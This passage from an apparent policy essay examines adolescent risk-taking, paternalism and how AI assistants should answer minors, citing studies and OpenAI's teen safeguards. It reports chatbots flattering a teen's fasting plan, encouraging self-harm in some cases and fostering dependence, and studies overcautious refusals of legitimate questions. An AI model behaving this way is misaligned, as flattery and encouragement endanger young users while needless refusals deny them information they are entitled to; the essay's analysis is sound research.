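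In the meta-analysis, peers had a significant effect only when they expressed a liking for risk. Reynolds found much the same in the dissertation *Analogue Study of Peer Influence on Risk-Taking Behavior in Older Adolescents*. Older adolescents took more risks when peers encouraged them, but not when peers were merely present.

Defoe and colleagues found no overall effect of peers among 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16. The pupils played a driving game in which they could brake at a yellow light and lose three seconds, or drive on and risk losing six in a crash. Boys and girls took equal risks alone, but boys took more than girls when they played with two classmates of the same sex. Age made no difference to the effect of peers. The comparison was rather weak, because pupils in the "alone" condition sat in a classroom with others, and only 79 of the 120 pupils in the peer groups finished the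 game. The game does seem to reflect real-life risk-taking, since pupils who took more risks in it also reported more drinking, delinquency and dangerous behaviour in traffic.

A teenager typing to an assistant alone in her room has no audience, so peer encouragement is a better comparison than the mere presence of peers. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, describes sycophancy in *AI Chatbots* (2026) as a feature that may contribute to harm. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to put agreement ahead of accuracy. An assistant that tells a 14-year-old her three-day fast is a great plan is doing roughly what the encouraging peers in the experiments did. But those peers were people, and teenagers may care less about a chatbot's approval than about a classmate's.

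### Is a conversation with an assistant calm or heated?

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of research and expert opinion, makes much the same distinction between calm and heated decisions, and adds that a general chatbot can become a companion in private. The same product may therefore play a part in both kinds of decision.

Teenagers usually ask homework questions in calm conditions. They can take their time, reread the answer and check it elsewhere, and a mistake does little harm. They may know less than adults and need simpler explanations, but nothing in the research on risk-taking suggests that they can't handle the answers. The situation is different when a teenager at a party, surrounded by friends, asks how many pills are safe to take, even though that is also a factual question.

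A distressed teenager who messages an assistant at midnight may give too little weight to how she will feel tomorrow, and the reply can slow her down or encourage her to act. Adults in distress also make poor decisions, so age explains only part of the danger. JCOTS describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had harmed them severely. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, these percentages don't apply to ordinary users.

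A friendship that a chatbot simulates for months is harder to classify. A teenager might open the app calmly every evening and never make a decision that resembles running a yellow light. The laboratory tasks measured choices made within minutes, so they provide little evidence about attachment that develops slowly. Neugnot-Cerioli's concern is that adolescents learn to get along with people through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and a chatbot that is always available and agreeable gives them little practice. The argument is plausible, but it rests on general research into social learning and on what experts told her, not on measurements of teenagers who use chatbots this way.

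Some experimental support comes from a study of the general population. JCOTS describes how the study assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to chat with different AI systems. Those who received uncritical affirmation found later interactions with people more effortful and less satisfying. If chatbots have this effect at any age, it could matter more to someone who is still learning to make friends, but the experiment didn't test that.

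Defoe and colleagues describe an experiment in which a watching peer increased risk-taking among younger adolescents mainly on a calm version of a task, and among older ones mainly on an emotional version. A 13-year-old may therefore be open to influence even in a conversation that seems calm.

### How many young people use chatbots, and for what?

JCOTS cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots and 28% said they did so almost daily. ChatGPT was the most popular, at 59%. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots most often for schoolwork and information, and fewer used them for advice and conversation.

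Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely. Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had used one, whereas only 9% of those in the Pew survey used Character.AI, which people use mainly to talk with fictional characters. Much of the difference probably comes from how "companion" is defined, because a teenager who tells ChatGPT about her day may count as using one. In a British survey, 78% of teenagers who used companions said they preferred ChatGPT. A rule that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of this use.

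RAND and Harvard researchers estimated that 13.1% of young Americans, about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. The rate was 22.2% among those aged 18 and over, so this use seems to increase as people reach adulthood. In Neugnot-Cerioli's British figures, 35% of children who answered said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

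These surveys show who talks to chatbots about their feelings, but not how the conversations affect them. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, or become lonelier because she uses it, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested the effect of a chatbot's manner directly in *I am here for you*. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations in random order. Both were about a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot said that it cared, was proud of the student and was always there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it said that AI doesn't have feelings and talked about what students generally experience.

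Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% the transparent one, and 19% had no preference. Another 27 adolescents wanted to talk to neither. Parents were more divided, with 53% for the relational version and 29% for the transparent one. (The paper describes the parents' question both as a choice for their child and as a choice for themselves, so the comparison is a little unclear.) The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

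| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Everyone read both conversations in random order, so the researchers can say that the differences between the conversations caused the difference in ratings. It is less clear which of those differences mattered. The relational chatbot was warmer, spoke as "I" and made promises. The transparent one denied having feelings, referred to itself as "AI" and cited research. Kim and colleagues didn't test a warm chatbot that also said plainly that it was software, which many companies would probably like to build.

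They conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their model. But the difference was 0.41 points, larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. I would be wary of concluding that the plainer style is just as helpful.

The link between vulnerability and preferring the relational chatbot is only a correlation. Adolescents who preferred it reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents reported weaker family relationships. On the anxiety scale (average 50, standard deviation 10), the relational group averaged 51.3 and the transparent group 44.9. So the relational group was close to average, and the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average. The groups did not differ in depression. Vulnerable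 teenagers may well be more drawn to a relational chatbot, but most teenagers who like one are probably not struggling.

Kim and colleagues didn't analyse any ratings by adults, so they can't show that adolescents are more susceptible than adults. Younger participants trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, but age accounted for only about 2% of the differences in trust. Participants read conversations instead of having them, and the researchers didn't measure reliance or harm. In an earlier study they cite, people who talked to a relational chatbot for a week felt a stronger bond with it than others felt with a less relational one. That suggests the effect extends to real conversations, although a bond isn't necessarily harmful.

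### Are minors at greater risk than adults?

JCOTS mentions a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide after using Character.AI, and other cases involving general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A suicide usually has several causes, and individual cases can't show how much a chatbot contributed or how often this happens. But if a case shows that a chatbot responded dangerously, that is reason enough to fix the chatbot.

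Much of the other evidence that JCOTS reviews is descriptive. Researchers who read 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by self-described 13- to 17-year-olds found that use often began with comfort or creative play and could grow into an intense attachment, with lost sleep, worse schoolwork and isolation. People with a problem are more likely to post about it, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common such attachments are. In another study, researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to test 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots 22.2%. The study is good evidence about the products, but it didn't measure what happens to teenagers who use them.

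Nearly 40% of the teenage AI companion users in Common Sense Media's survey said they had used social skills they practised with the AI in their relationships with people. This benefit is self-reported, like the reports of harm, and deserves the same caution.

The American Psychological Association recommends chatbot safeguards for minors on developmental grounds. JCOTS sets out a similar argument that manipulative design may work better on minors because their self-control and responses to reward are still developing. But the association warns, in guidance that JCOTS quotes, that age "is not a foolproof marker for maturity". It lists temperament, isolation, trauma and mental health among the reasons adolescents react differently to the same content.

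JCOTS puts more weight on what minors and adults have in common. It found documented harm in both groups, limited evidence specific to minors, and little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It recommends reducing extreme harms for users of all ages and doesn't think legislators should wait for conclusive research. It cites social media as a precedent. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies found only a small negative correlation between social media use and adolescents' well-being, based mostly on weak research, yet some individual children suffered serious harm.

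The two positions are compatible on most points. Harm to adults is a reason to protect adults, but teenagers may still face additional risk. Showing that a chatbot endangers a 15-year-old more than a 25-year-old would require comparing the two ages, and neither posts by teenagers nor an experiment on 11- to 15-year-olds does that. For now the claim rests mostly on what psychologists know about reward, encouragement and inexperience. Under the dual systems model, risk-taking peaks after 13, so the case for protecting 13-year-olds more than 17-year-olds rests on different evidence, mainly the survey finding that younger teenagers are more willing to trust a chatbot's advice.

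## What claim do adolescents have to know and decide for themselves?

Even if chatbots endangered a 15-year-old more than a 25-year-old, a company would need a further reason to restrict the 15-year-old. Adults smoke, gamble and turn down medical treatment, and most people think they are entitled to. *Youth as moral opportunity*, which concerns young offenders, makes a similar point about punishment. Impulsiveness can count as a vice in an adult and an excuse in a teenager, so the psychological difference can't justify different treatment without an explanation of why it matters morally.

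Someone acts *paternalistically* when they override another person's choice for that person's own good. *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* (Godwin, 2020) limits the word to force and coercion. An assistant that won't answer a 16-year-old's question doesn't force her to do anything, so it is paternalistic only in a looser sense. But if it would have answered an adult and refuses her for her own good, the refusal still has to be justified to her.

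### Why children are the exception

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that adults usually know their own goals and circumstances better than anyone who might interfere, and that they benefit from using their own judgement even when they use it badly. Mill excluded children and young people below the legal age of adulthood from this argument because they "must be protected against their own actions". But Godwin points out that he did not allow the same protection for adults who were "equally incapable of self-government", so even Mill's position seems to depend on something besides competence.

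Mill's argument also depends on adults being fairly good judges of their own interests. Franklin-Hall notes in *On Becoming an Adult* (2013) that psychologists have found people are bad at judging probabilities and predicting their own feelings. If only welfare counted, this poor judgment would justify far more interference with adults than liberals accept. Many philosophers therefore say that an adult has authority over her own life as a moral equal, whether or not she uses it wisely. They then have to explain why a child doesn't have the same authority.

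In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro considers the explanation that children choose badly, but prefers another. She thinks children's choices are not yet fully their own, because they have no settled point of view from which to decide which impulses to act on. Her earlier article, *What is a child?* (1999), describes treating someone like a child as treating her choices as "not quite her own to make". Children work their way out of this condition partly through play, by trying out different selves, and Schapiro thinks adolescents do much the same more earnestly.

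This describes a four-year-old well but is much less convincing at 16. Godwin objects that any such standard will be either too high or too low. In a 20-year study of moral reasoning, fewer than 10% of participants had ever reasoned from their own principles, rather than accepted rules, by the age of 36. Requiring such reasoning for a choice to count as one's own would therefore exclude most adults, while requiring only that people put their impulses in some sort of order would include nearly all schoolchildren. Schapiro can partly answer this objection, because she allows for an intermediate stage in which a person has adult authority over some parts of life and not others. That sounds more like a 16-year-old, though it leaves open which parts of life those are.

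In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some rights in trust for children, and that a parent can violate these rights in advance by closing off options before the child is old enough to choose among them. This is a good reason to keep a 10-year-old in school. But Feinberg also held that nobody may force a mature adult to keep her options open. If a 16-year-old can already choose competently, it isn't obvious why anyone may force her to keep hers open.

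### A competent 16-year-old and an incompetent adult

Godwin imagines two hospital patients, aged 12 and 42, with the same foot infection. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the numbers, what death is and what life with a prosthetic foot would be like, and both choose antibiotics alone. The doctor tells the 42-year-old that this is a poor choice but his to make, and tells the 12-year-old that her choice need not be respected because she is a child. The doctor can't say that the man has used superior judgement, because he has made the same poor choice. He may well be better at managing money or keeping a job, but those skills didn't improve this decision.

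Many readers will still side with the doctor when the patient is 12, but doing so is harder when the patient is 16, because adolescents that age reason nearly as well as adults when they are calm.

In her other example, two adults and two children eat in a way that threatens their health. One adult and one child have enough self-control to change after reading an educational webpage, while the other two would change only under mild coercion. If competence were what mattered, it would be wrong to coerce the self-controlled child, and coercing the adult who lacks self-control would be as acceptable as coercing the child who lacks it. Few people would accept both conclusions. Godwin treats the webpage as the alternative to paternalism, and an assistant that explains to a teenager how dieting works is doing roughly what the webpage does.

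One reply is that age is a convenient stand-in for competence. But a stand-in doesn't help the doctor, who has already spoken to both patients and knows what they understand. Whether that convenience makes a fixed age line fair is a separate question.

In *Sailing Alone*, Anderson and Claassen (2012) discuss Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who in 2009, at age 13, set out to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone, and who succeeded in January 2012. They see a dilemma in how to treat someone like her. Fairness seems to require letting people do whatever they are competent to do, at any age, but that ignores childhood as a distinct stage of life that ends at a specific age. They describe childhood as a whole "regime" in which children have limited liability, parents have duties to supervise, and the purpose is to develop autonomy. They conclude that society should not let individual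 children qualify for adulthood by passing a test. A child who did so would presumably lose the protections of childhood as well as its restrictions.

### An answer from life stages

Franklin-Hall accepts that competence can't separate people aged about 14 to 18 from adults, because abilities vary too much within both groups, but he still defends treating them differently. He argues that adults are owed the chance to direct their lives as a whole, which he calls *life authorship*. They exercise it mainly through large decisions about work, family and values. Taking these decisions away from a 40-year-old interrupts a life she has already built. A 16-year-old has not yet taken on adult roles, and everyone knows that she will get full authority in a few years, so making her wait does not deny that her life is hers to lead.

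On this view, a parent may be stricter with her 16-year-old than with her 22-year-old, even if she admits the younger one is more mature. The view also explains why adults may educate teenagers beyond the minimum they need to get by, which would be hard to justify if adults lost all authority over teenagers as soon as the teenagers were minimally competent.

Franklin-Hall limits when adults may restrict a teenager's choices. A restriction must be likely to benefit her, so it is unjustified where she would do better deciding for herself, even if only by learning from a mistake. In his view, teenagers also have rights of conscience as soon as they have convictions. Some choices can't wait until adulthood, and for these he asks whether the restriction would still leave the future adult an adequate range of options. By this test, adults may stop a teenager from leaving school to become a professional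 athlete, but they may not force her to carry a pregnancy to term. He concedes that the age at which youth ends is largely a matter of convention, so his argument supports some period of restriction but doesn't show that it should last until 18.

Franklin-Hall has since applied his view to medical decisions. Skelton, Black and Forsberg, in *Treating Adolescents Differently*, object that he gives too much weight to whether a decision can be postponed. They imagine Hilary, a 16-year-old with Crohn's disease who understands his situation and refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because it conflicts with his values. As they read Franklin-Hall, the refusal should stand, because the decision can't wait and it fits Hilary's values. They find that conclusion hard to accept. English law is partly consistent with their view, since a competent 16-year-old's consent is enough for a doctor to go ahead,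 but a parent or court may be able to override a refusal.

Skelton and colleagues explain the asymmetry by appealing to a good they call *shielding*, which is protection from the full effect of one's own decisions. When a 16-year-old accepts treatment, the doctor has already judged it to be in her interests, so she has a safety net. She has none when she refuses, so someone else should review the decision. This explanation fits the hospital cases well but is a weaker reply to Godwin, who could ask why shielding is good for a 16-year-old and not for a 30-year-old. They answer that what makes a life go well changes gradually as people mature. That is plausible, but it comes close to restating the intuition that needed explaining.

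Another objection is that restriction feels humiliating at the time. Franklin-Hall says that adolescents don't generally find limits demeaning if adults apply them sincerely and sensibly. Godwin thinks that much of the harm in paternalism is the humiliation of having one's will overridden, that children feel it too, and that adults tend to find children's embarrassment funny. Neither offers much evidence about how common the feeling is. It probably depends on how the adult behaves. A 17-year-old is unlikely to find it sensible when an assistant lectures her about a question she asked for a biology class.

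The life-stage argument also justifies delaying decisions much better than it justifies withholding facts. A 16-year-old who has to wait until 18 to sign a lease loses little, but one who asks how soon after sex emergency contraception has to be taken needs the answer right away. The argument was also made about parents and schools, which know the young person and have some responsibility for her. A company that has never met her and earns money from her use of its product has a weaker claim to decide what is good for her.

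Adolescents' present interests matter as well as their preparation for adulthood. In *The New Law of the Child*, Dailey and Rosenbury criticise American law for reducing children's interests to dependency and future autonomy, and they list exposure to new ideas among the interests children have now. A 15-year-old may want to understand a war, a religion or her own body simply because she is curious.

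### What tests of competence find

Psychologists and doctors have directly tested whether young people can make medical decisions. They usually look for four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about benefits and risks, and communicating a choice (Vrouenraets, de Vries and colleagues, 2022, *Medical decision-making competence regarding puberty suppression*). Competence is specific to each decision, so a person may be competent to decide about a vaccination but not about heart surgery.

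The best-known study is by Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell, who in 1982 gave hypothetical treatment dilemmas to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. Overall, the 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, but the treatments they preferred were about as reasonable. With only 24 people at each age, the study could have missed a modest difference between 14-year-olds and 21-year-olds. A frightened patient facing a real decision may also reason less well than these volunteers did.

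For the 2014 study *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*, Irma Hein and colleagues interviewed 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible to join a medical study. The structured interview took 15 to 20 minutes and covered the four abilities. Patients older than 11.2 years were generally competent to decide about taking part, while those much younger than 10 generally were not. In a later pilot study on genetic testing, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, the corresponding ages were 11.8 and 10.0.

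These ages are well below about 16, when cognitive capacity levels off. The two findings are compatible because being competent means reaching a threshold. A 12-year-old can understand a clinical trial well enough to decide about it and still have a worse memory than she will have at 16. The choice of threshold also affects the result. In the genetic testing study, the interview classified more children as competent than the reference standard did.

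Adolescents can be judged competent to consent to a treatment without grasping everything at stake. At Dutch clinics, a study using a structured interview found 89% of patients aged 10 to 18 competent to consent to puberty-suppressing drugs. In a later study at the same clinics, Vrouenraets and colleagues interviewed transgender adolescents who had taken the drugs, some of their parents, and clinicians. Most said the adolescents had not fully understood the treatment and its consequences but had still been able to decide about it. One parent recalled that her daughter, at 12, knew what osteoporosis was but didn't care yet. Appreciating a distant consequence seems harder than understanding it, which fits the evidence that young people discount the future more heavily than adults.

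These interviews, like the laboratory tests of reasoning, took place in fairly calm conditions with an adult present. They support letting a 14-year-old take part in a planned medical decision, but they are poor evidence of what she would decide alone late at night.

### The Gillick test

English law turned the idea of individual competence into a rule. In 1980 the government advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could give contraceptive advice and treatment to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick asked her local health authority to promise that no doctor would give her daughters such advice or treatment without her consent. It refused, and she sued. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two.

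Lord Scarman, one of the majority, held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what is proposed. For contraception, he required the girl to understand the medical advice and also the moral and family questions involved, including her relationship with her parents and the emotional effects of pregnancy. Lord Fraser added that the doctor should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents, and should go ahead only if she is likely to have sex anyway, her health would probably suffer without contraception, and treatment is in her best interests. Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues (2013), in *Observational research with adolescents*, summarise the resulting British rule for under-16s as requiring counselling, a wish not to involve the parents, and sufficient maturity.

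The majority also rejected the argument that a doctor who helped a girl below the age of sexual consent must be encouraging a crime, since a doctor could be acting in good faith to protect her health. The age of consent was still there to protect her from people who might exploit her, but it was not a reason to deny her medical advice. Doctors must still look out for signs of abuse.

Under a fixed age, everyone gains the power to decide on the same birthday, and nobody has to assess them. English statute sets this age at 16 for consent to medical treatment. Under the *Gillick* test, a doctor may find a 14-year-old competent to accept contraception but not a riskier treatment, and may give two 14-year-olds different answers to the same request. This gives the doctor more discretion, and the doctor may be wrong or biased.

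Courts have struggled not to turn the test back into an age limit. Vrouenraets and colleagues recount that in December 2020 the High Court in London found under-16s highly unlikely to be competent to consent to puberty suppression, and that the Court of Appeal overturned this in September 2021. The appeal judges held that it was up to doctors to judge competence by assessing each patient.

### Evolving capacities

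The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every country except the United States has ratified, takes a similar approach without requiring a test. Article 5 protects parents' right and duty to guide a child in line with the child's *evolving capacities*, so guidance should give way to self-direction as the child becomes more able. Article 12 requires adults to give a child's views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child", and Article 13 gives children a right to seek and receive information of all kinds, subject to limits such as the protection of public health. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, so the Convention supports both protection and autonomy, but it doesn't specify how much weight a 15-year-old's view deserves.

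The committee that monitors the Convention publishes General Comments, which are authoritative interpretations but not binding law. In *General Comment No. 20* (2016), on adolescence, the committee says that countries may set a minimum age for consenting to treatment, but that younger adolescents who show sufficient understanding should also be able to consent. It says confidential medical counselling and advice should be available to adolescents of any age without a parent's permission. The committee therefore gives adolescents a stronger claim to know than to decide.

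*General Comment No. 25* (2021) applies the Convention to the digital environment. The committee says that children act more independently of their parents online, and that both the risks and the opportunities change with age. It wants governments to protect children from harmful content, but it also says that online prevention or counselling services should not need a parent's consent to help a child. It is unclear whether a general chatbot counts as such a service, because many teenagers use one that way but nobody has designed or staffed it as one.

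### When protection does harm

A teenager who expects an adult to report her to her parents may stop asking for help. In a 2002 study, Diane Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using all sexual health services, drop some of them, or delay testing or treatment for HIV and other infections. The girls were predicting their own behaviour, and girls who already use a confidential clinic may care more about secrecy than most. But even if half of the 59% were wrong, a rule meant to involve parents would have led many girls to give up or delay care.

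Ruiz-Canela and colleagues describe similar effects in research. In one study of 12- to 17-year-olds, 8% would report suicidal thoughts if promised confidentiality, but only 1% if the researchers would tell their parents. In a depression screening programme, requiring parents' active permission lowered participation and disproportionately excluded the students at highest risk. Such safeguards may therefore miss the teenagers who need them most.

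None of these studies involved chatbots, but OpenAI's alerts to linked parents could have the same effect. A teenager who knows about the alerts may say less, and one who doesn't know may feel betrayed when her mother brings up the conversation. Alerts may still be justified, because a parent warned in time may save a child's life. But these risks are a reason to reserve alerts for serious danger and to tell teenagers beforehand what will trigger them. Some parents are also the source of the danger, and Ruiz-Canela and colleagues note that disclosing suicidal thoughts to a family can increase the risk when trouble at home caused them.

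Withholding information also does harm, though that harm is harder to measure. A girl who gets no answer about contraception may ask a friend who knows less. Someone who has taken too many painkillers and is afraid to tell anyone needs to be told to get medical help even if she feels well.

### An assistant cannot examine anyone

A company could reply that this approach suits doctors but not AI assistants. A doctor applying the *Gillick* test meets the patient, can ask her to explain the treatment in her own words, and may notice if an older boyfriend answers for her. The interview in the Dutch study took at least 15 minutes. According to Vrouenraets and colleagues, even clinicians who meet their patients repeatedly find competence difficult to assess. An assistant reads a few lines of text, often without knowing the writer's age or whether she is alone. It can't responsibly certify that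 a 15-year-old is competent, and if it quizzed her, she could look up the answers.

The reply is right about certification, but doctors apply the *Gillick* test before they treat someone, and nobody has to pass it to read a leaflet. If an assistant explains how the contraceptive pill works, a doctor or pharmacist will usually still see the girl before she gets it, so the safety net that Skelton and colleagues describe remains in place. If it writes her a plan for eating 600 calories a day, she can start tonight without anyone checking whether she should. The assistant's inability to examine her is a good reason for caution about instructions she can carry out alone, but a much weaker reason to withhold explanations, especially ones that lead her to somebody who can examine her.

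A user's messages may also be more informative than her age. Godwin argues that direct evidence about a person is normally a fairer basis for paternalism than a broad category. If a user writes that she hasn't eaten for three days, that is direct evidence, and it calls for the same concern whether she is 15 or 42. An assistant can't examine a 42-year-old either, but few people would accept that as a reason to refuse his ordinary questions about diet.

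## Which differences in behaviour does the evidence justify?

Teenagers have less self-restraint than adults on average, but a company can't work out which answers to change from that fact alone. To justify treating a 15-year-old differently from a 30-year-old, it has to show that some weakness is more common at 15, that a feature of the conversation exploits it, and that the restriction does young people less harm than it prevents.

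A rule against praising a 14-year-old's plan to fast for three days passes this test, because praise may work like encouragement from peers and she loses nothing of value without it. A rule against explaining what fasting does to the body does not, because the explanation doesn't make it harder for her to restrain herself, and withholding it could leave her unaware of the danger.

If adults share the weakness, the company should protect everyone, regardless of age. The amount of evidence a rule needs also depends on what users would lose. A ban on praising dangerous fasts needs little, because hardly anyone would miss the praise, while a ban on discussing drugs needs a lot. Companies can easily underestimate that loss, because they are likely to hear about it when their chatbot encourages a fast, but not when a girl asks a sensible question, gets a refusal and gives up.

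In the table below, support is strong when good evidence backs all three parts of the test. It is moderate when at least one part rests on inference, for instance from experiments with friends instead of chatbots. It is weak when a part is missing or the evidence points the other way. These grades are judgements, and someone who cares mainly about preventing rare disasters could reasonably raise some of them.

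| Kind of request | Difference for minors | Support | What adults should also get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and health information | Figures and wording that suit their age | Strong | Figures that suit adults |
| Factual and health information | Withholding the facts | Weak | |
| Advice on a considered choice | More attention to later consequences | Moderate | The same, where useful |
| Advice on a considered choice | Refusing to advise | Weak | |
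| Dangerous challenges and substances | No encouragement or instructions | Moderate | No encouragement |
| Eating disorders | No strict diet plans | Strong | No help with purging or starvation |
| Self-harm | Acting on fainter signs of danger | Moderate | No methods; crisis support |
| Simulated friendship | No professed feelings, no encouragement of dependence | Moderate | No encouragement of dependence |
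| Schoolwork | Hints before answers, by default | Moderate | The same, if they are studying |

The table omits sexual and romantic roleplay with minors because an assistant must never take part in it with anyone under 18, whatever the local age of sexual consent.

### Facts and considered choices

Giving a 15-year-old calorie figures that suit her age corrects a known error in chatbots' diet plans without restricting anything. Plainer wording also helps if it doesn't make the answer less accurate.

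The case for withholding facts is much weaker, because teenagers can reason well in calm conditions and accurate information about risks may protect them. Younger teenagers seem to trust a chatbot's advice more readily, which is a reason for the assistant to explain how certain an answer is and where to check it. A 13-year-old can use that information and wouldn't get it from a refusal.

A 16-year-old deciding whether to drop maths has weeks to think. Young people tend to discount the future more heavily than adults, so it makes sense for an assistant to spend a few more sentences on how the decision may look in five years. Many adults would benefit from this too. Refusing to advise her would be hard to defend, because she will decide anyway, with less information.

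Recognising a considered choice is harder. A teenager who asks whether to leave school may have thought about it for a month or may have argued with a teacher ten minutes ago, and the assistant has to judge which from the rest of what she writes.

### Danger, food and self-harm

OpenAI's teen rules group dangerous challenges with age-restricted goods, but the reasons for restricting them differ. If the law forbids selling alcohol to a 15-year-old, an assistant shouldn't help her buy it, whatever psychologists find about her judgement. The reason for restricting help with a dangerous dare spreading online is that adolescents are inclined to take risks when the odds are unknown and respond to encouragement. An assistant that cheers them on or supplies tips could plausibly add to the danger.

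The evidence gives only moderate support for refusing to coach a teenager through a dangerous dare, because it concerns encouragement from peers, not chatbots. The assistant should still tell her how people get hurt doing it. It shouldn't encourage adults to take such risks either, but it can treat them differently when they ask for instructions, since a 30-year-old may reasonably want a training plan for a dangerous sport.

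The case for refusing to give teenagers strict diet plans is stronger, because chatbots tend to set calories too low for a growing teenager, and a teenager can start the plan without anyone checking it. Refusing does little harm, because a teenager with a medical reason to lose weight should have a doctor or dietitian involved anyway. A moderate calorie deficit is an ordinary request for many adults, but nobody of any age needs help with purging or with eating nothing for days.

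Most protections against self-harm should not depend on age. An assistant shouldn't give methods to a suicidal 40-year-old, and he needs the crisis line as much as a 15-year-old does. Age should affect only how faint a sign prompts the assistant to act. General findings about impulse control give some reason to ask a teenager sooner whether she is safe, though distress impairs adults too. Asking does little harm, but alerting a parent can discourage teenagers from confiding, so it should require stronger signs.

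### Friendship and schoolwork

The experiment with a warm and a plain chatbot didn't compare adolescents with adults or measure harm, so the case for restricting simulated friendship depends heavily on teenagers losing little from the restriction. A teenager loses little if the assistant never claims to miss her, but she may lose a good deal if it responds coldly when she describes a bad day. The evidence that warmth itself does harm is weak.

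Adults should have the same protection as young users from assistants that encourage dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-test report released with its September model, says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. A company can make progress on this without knowing users' ages. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score on a new test of emotional reliance, which covered users in general, from 0.507 to 0.976 out of 1.

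In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI, and note that protecting the users least able to protect themselves tends to make systems safer for everyone. This applies well to protections against emotional dependence, but less well to limits on explicit fiction, because adults would lose something they may reasonably want.

The review also covers studies of schoolwork, in which children copied creative writing from a chatbot and asked for complete answers before attempting a task themselves. Some children went quiet when classmates used a chatbot's answer to dismiss them. These findings show that finished answers can replace practice, but they don't show that a 15-year-old is more tempted to skip it than a 30-year-old nursing student. Age is useful here mainly because nearly every 15-year-old is a student. One proposal in the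 review is to give hints first and a fuller solution on request. This default has little downside, since a teenager who has done the work and wants to check it can still get the answer.

### Refusing an answer or rewriting it

Many safety tools were built to find bad content, which makes refusal the easy option. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) sets out six policies for outside developers on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. A developer gives one of these policies and the text to be checked to gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model anyone can download. According to OpenAI, the model returns a verdict and its reasoning, and the developer decides what to do with them.

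The policies are useful to a small company that would otherwise have to write its own. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on them, and OpenAI calls them a starting point to combine with other safeguards. The list has no separate policy for self-harm or emotional dependence, though everyone.ai has since written one on exclusivity and overreliance. But when an answer is judged unsuitable for a teenager, the developer still has no better answer to send, and blocking it is the simplest option.

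An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, treat a bare refusal as a failure in its own right. Their system (the name stands for Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers) works in three steps:

1. A small classifier assigns the teenager's message to one of five areas: sex and boundaries, abuse and social harm, self-harm and distress, risky or illegal behaviour, or substance use. It chose correctly about 85% of the time.
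2. A language model answers as usual, and detectors check whether the answer is unsafe or a refusal.
3. If it is neither, the teenager receives it unchanged. Otherwise a language model rewrites it under rules for that area. For self-harm, the rewrite removes methods and doses, acknowledges the distress and encourages the teenager to seek support.

The researchers tested this on 513 prompts, mostly from two existing sets of child-safety questions, with 20 harmless ones added to check that the system left good answers alone. Four fairly small models answered every prompt, which gave 2,052 answers. Before rewriting, only 25 answers (1.22%) were unsafe, while about 11.6% were refusals. Rewriting reduced unsafe answers to 0.39% and refusals to 3.75%.

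Rewriting every answer, good or bad, worked less well. Refusals fell only to 9.11%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused more often than before. When the system rewrote only faulty answers, it made 96% of those from one model safe and helpful, but only 34% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, so a company would have to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

Rewriting the faulty answers improved their quality modestly. Two other models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, scored them before and after on a scale from 1 to 5. Usefulness of the information rose from 3.54 to 3.93, and suitability for adolescents from 4.24 to 4.42. If the original refusals already scored 3.54 for information, many of them must have offered some help. Counting refusals is a crude way to measure quality, because some requests, including any for sexual roleplay, should be refused, and a good answer may decline one thing and help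 with another.

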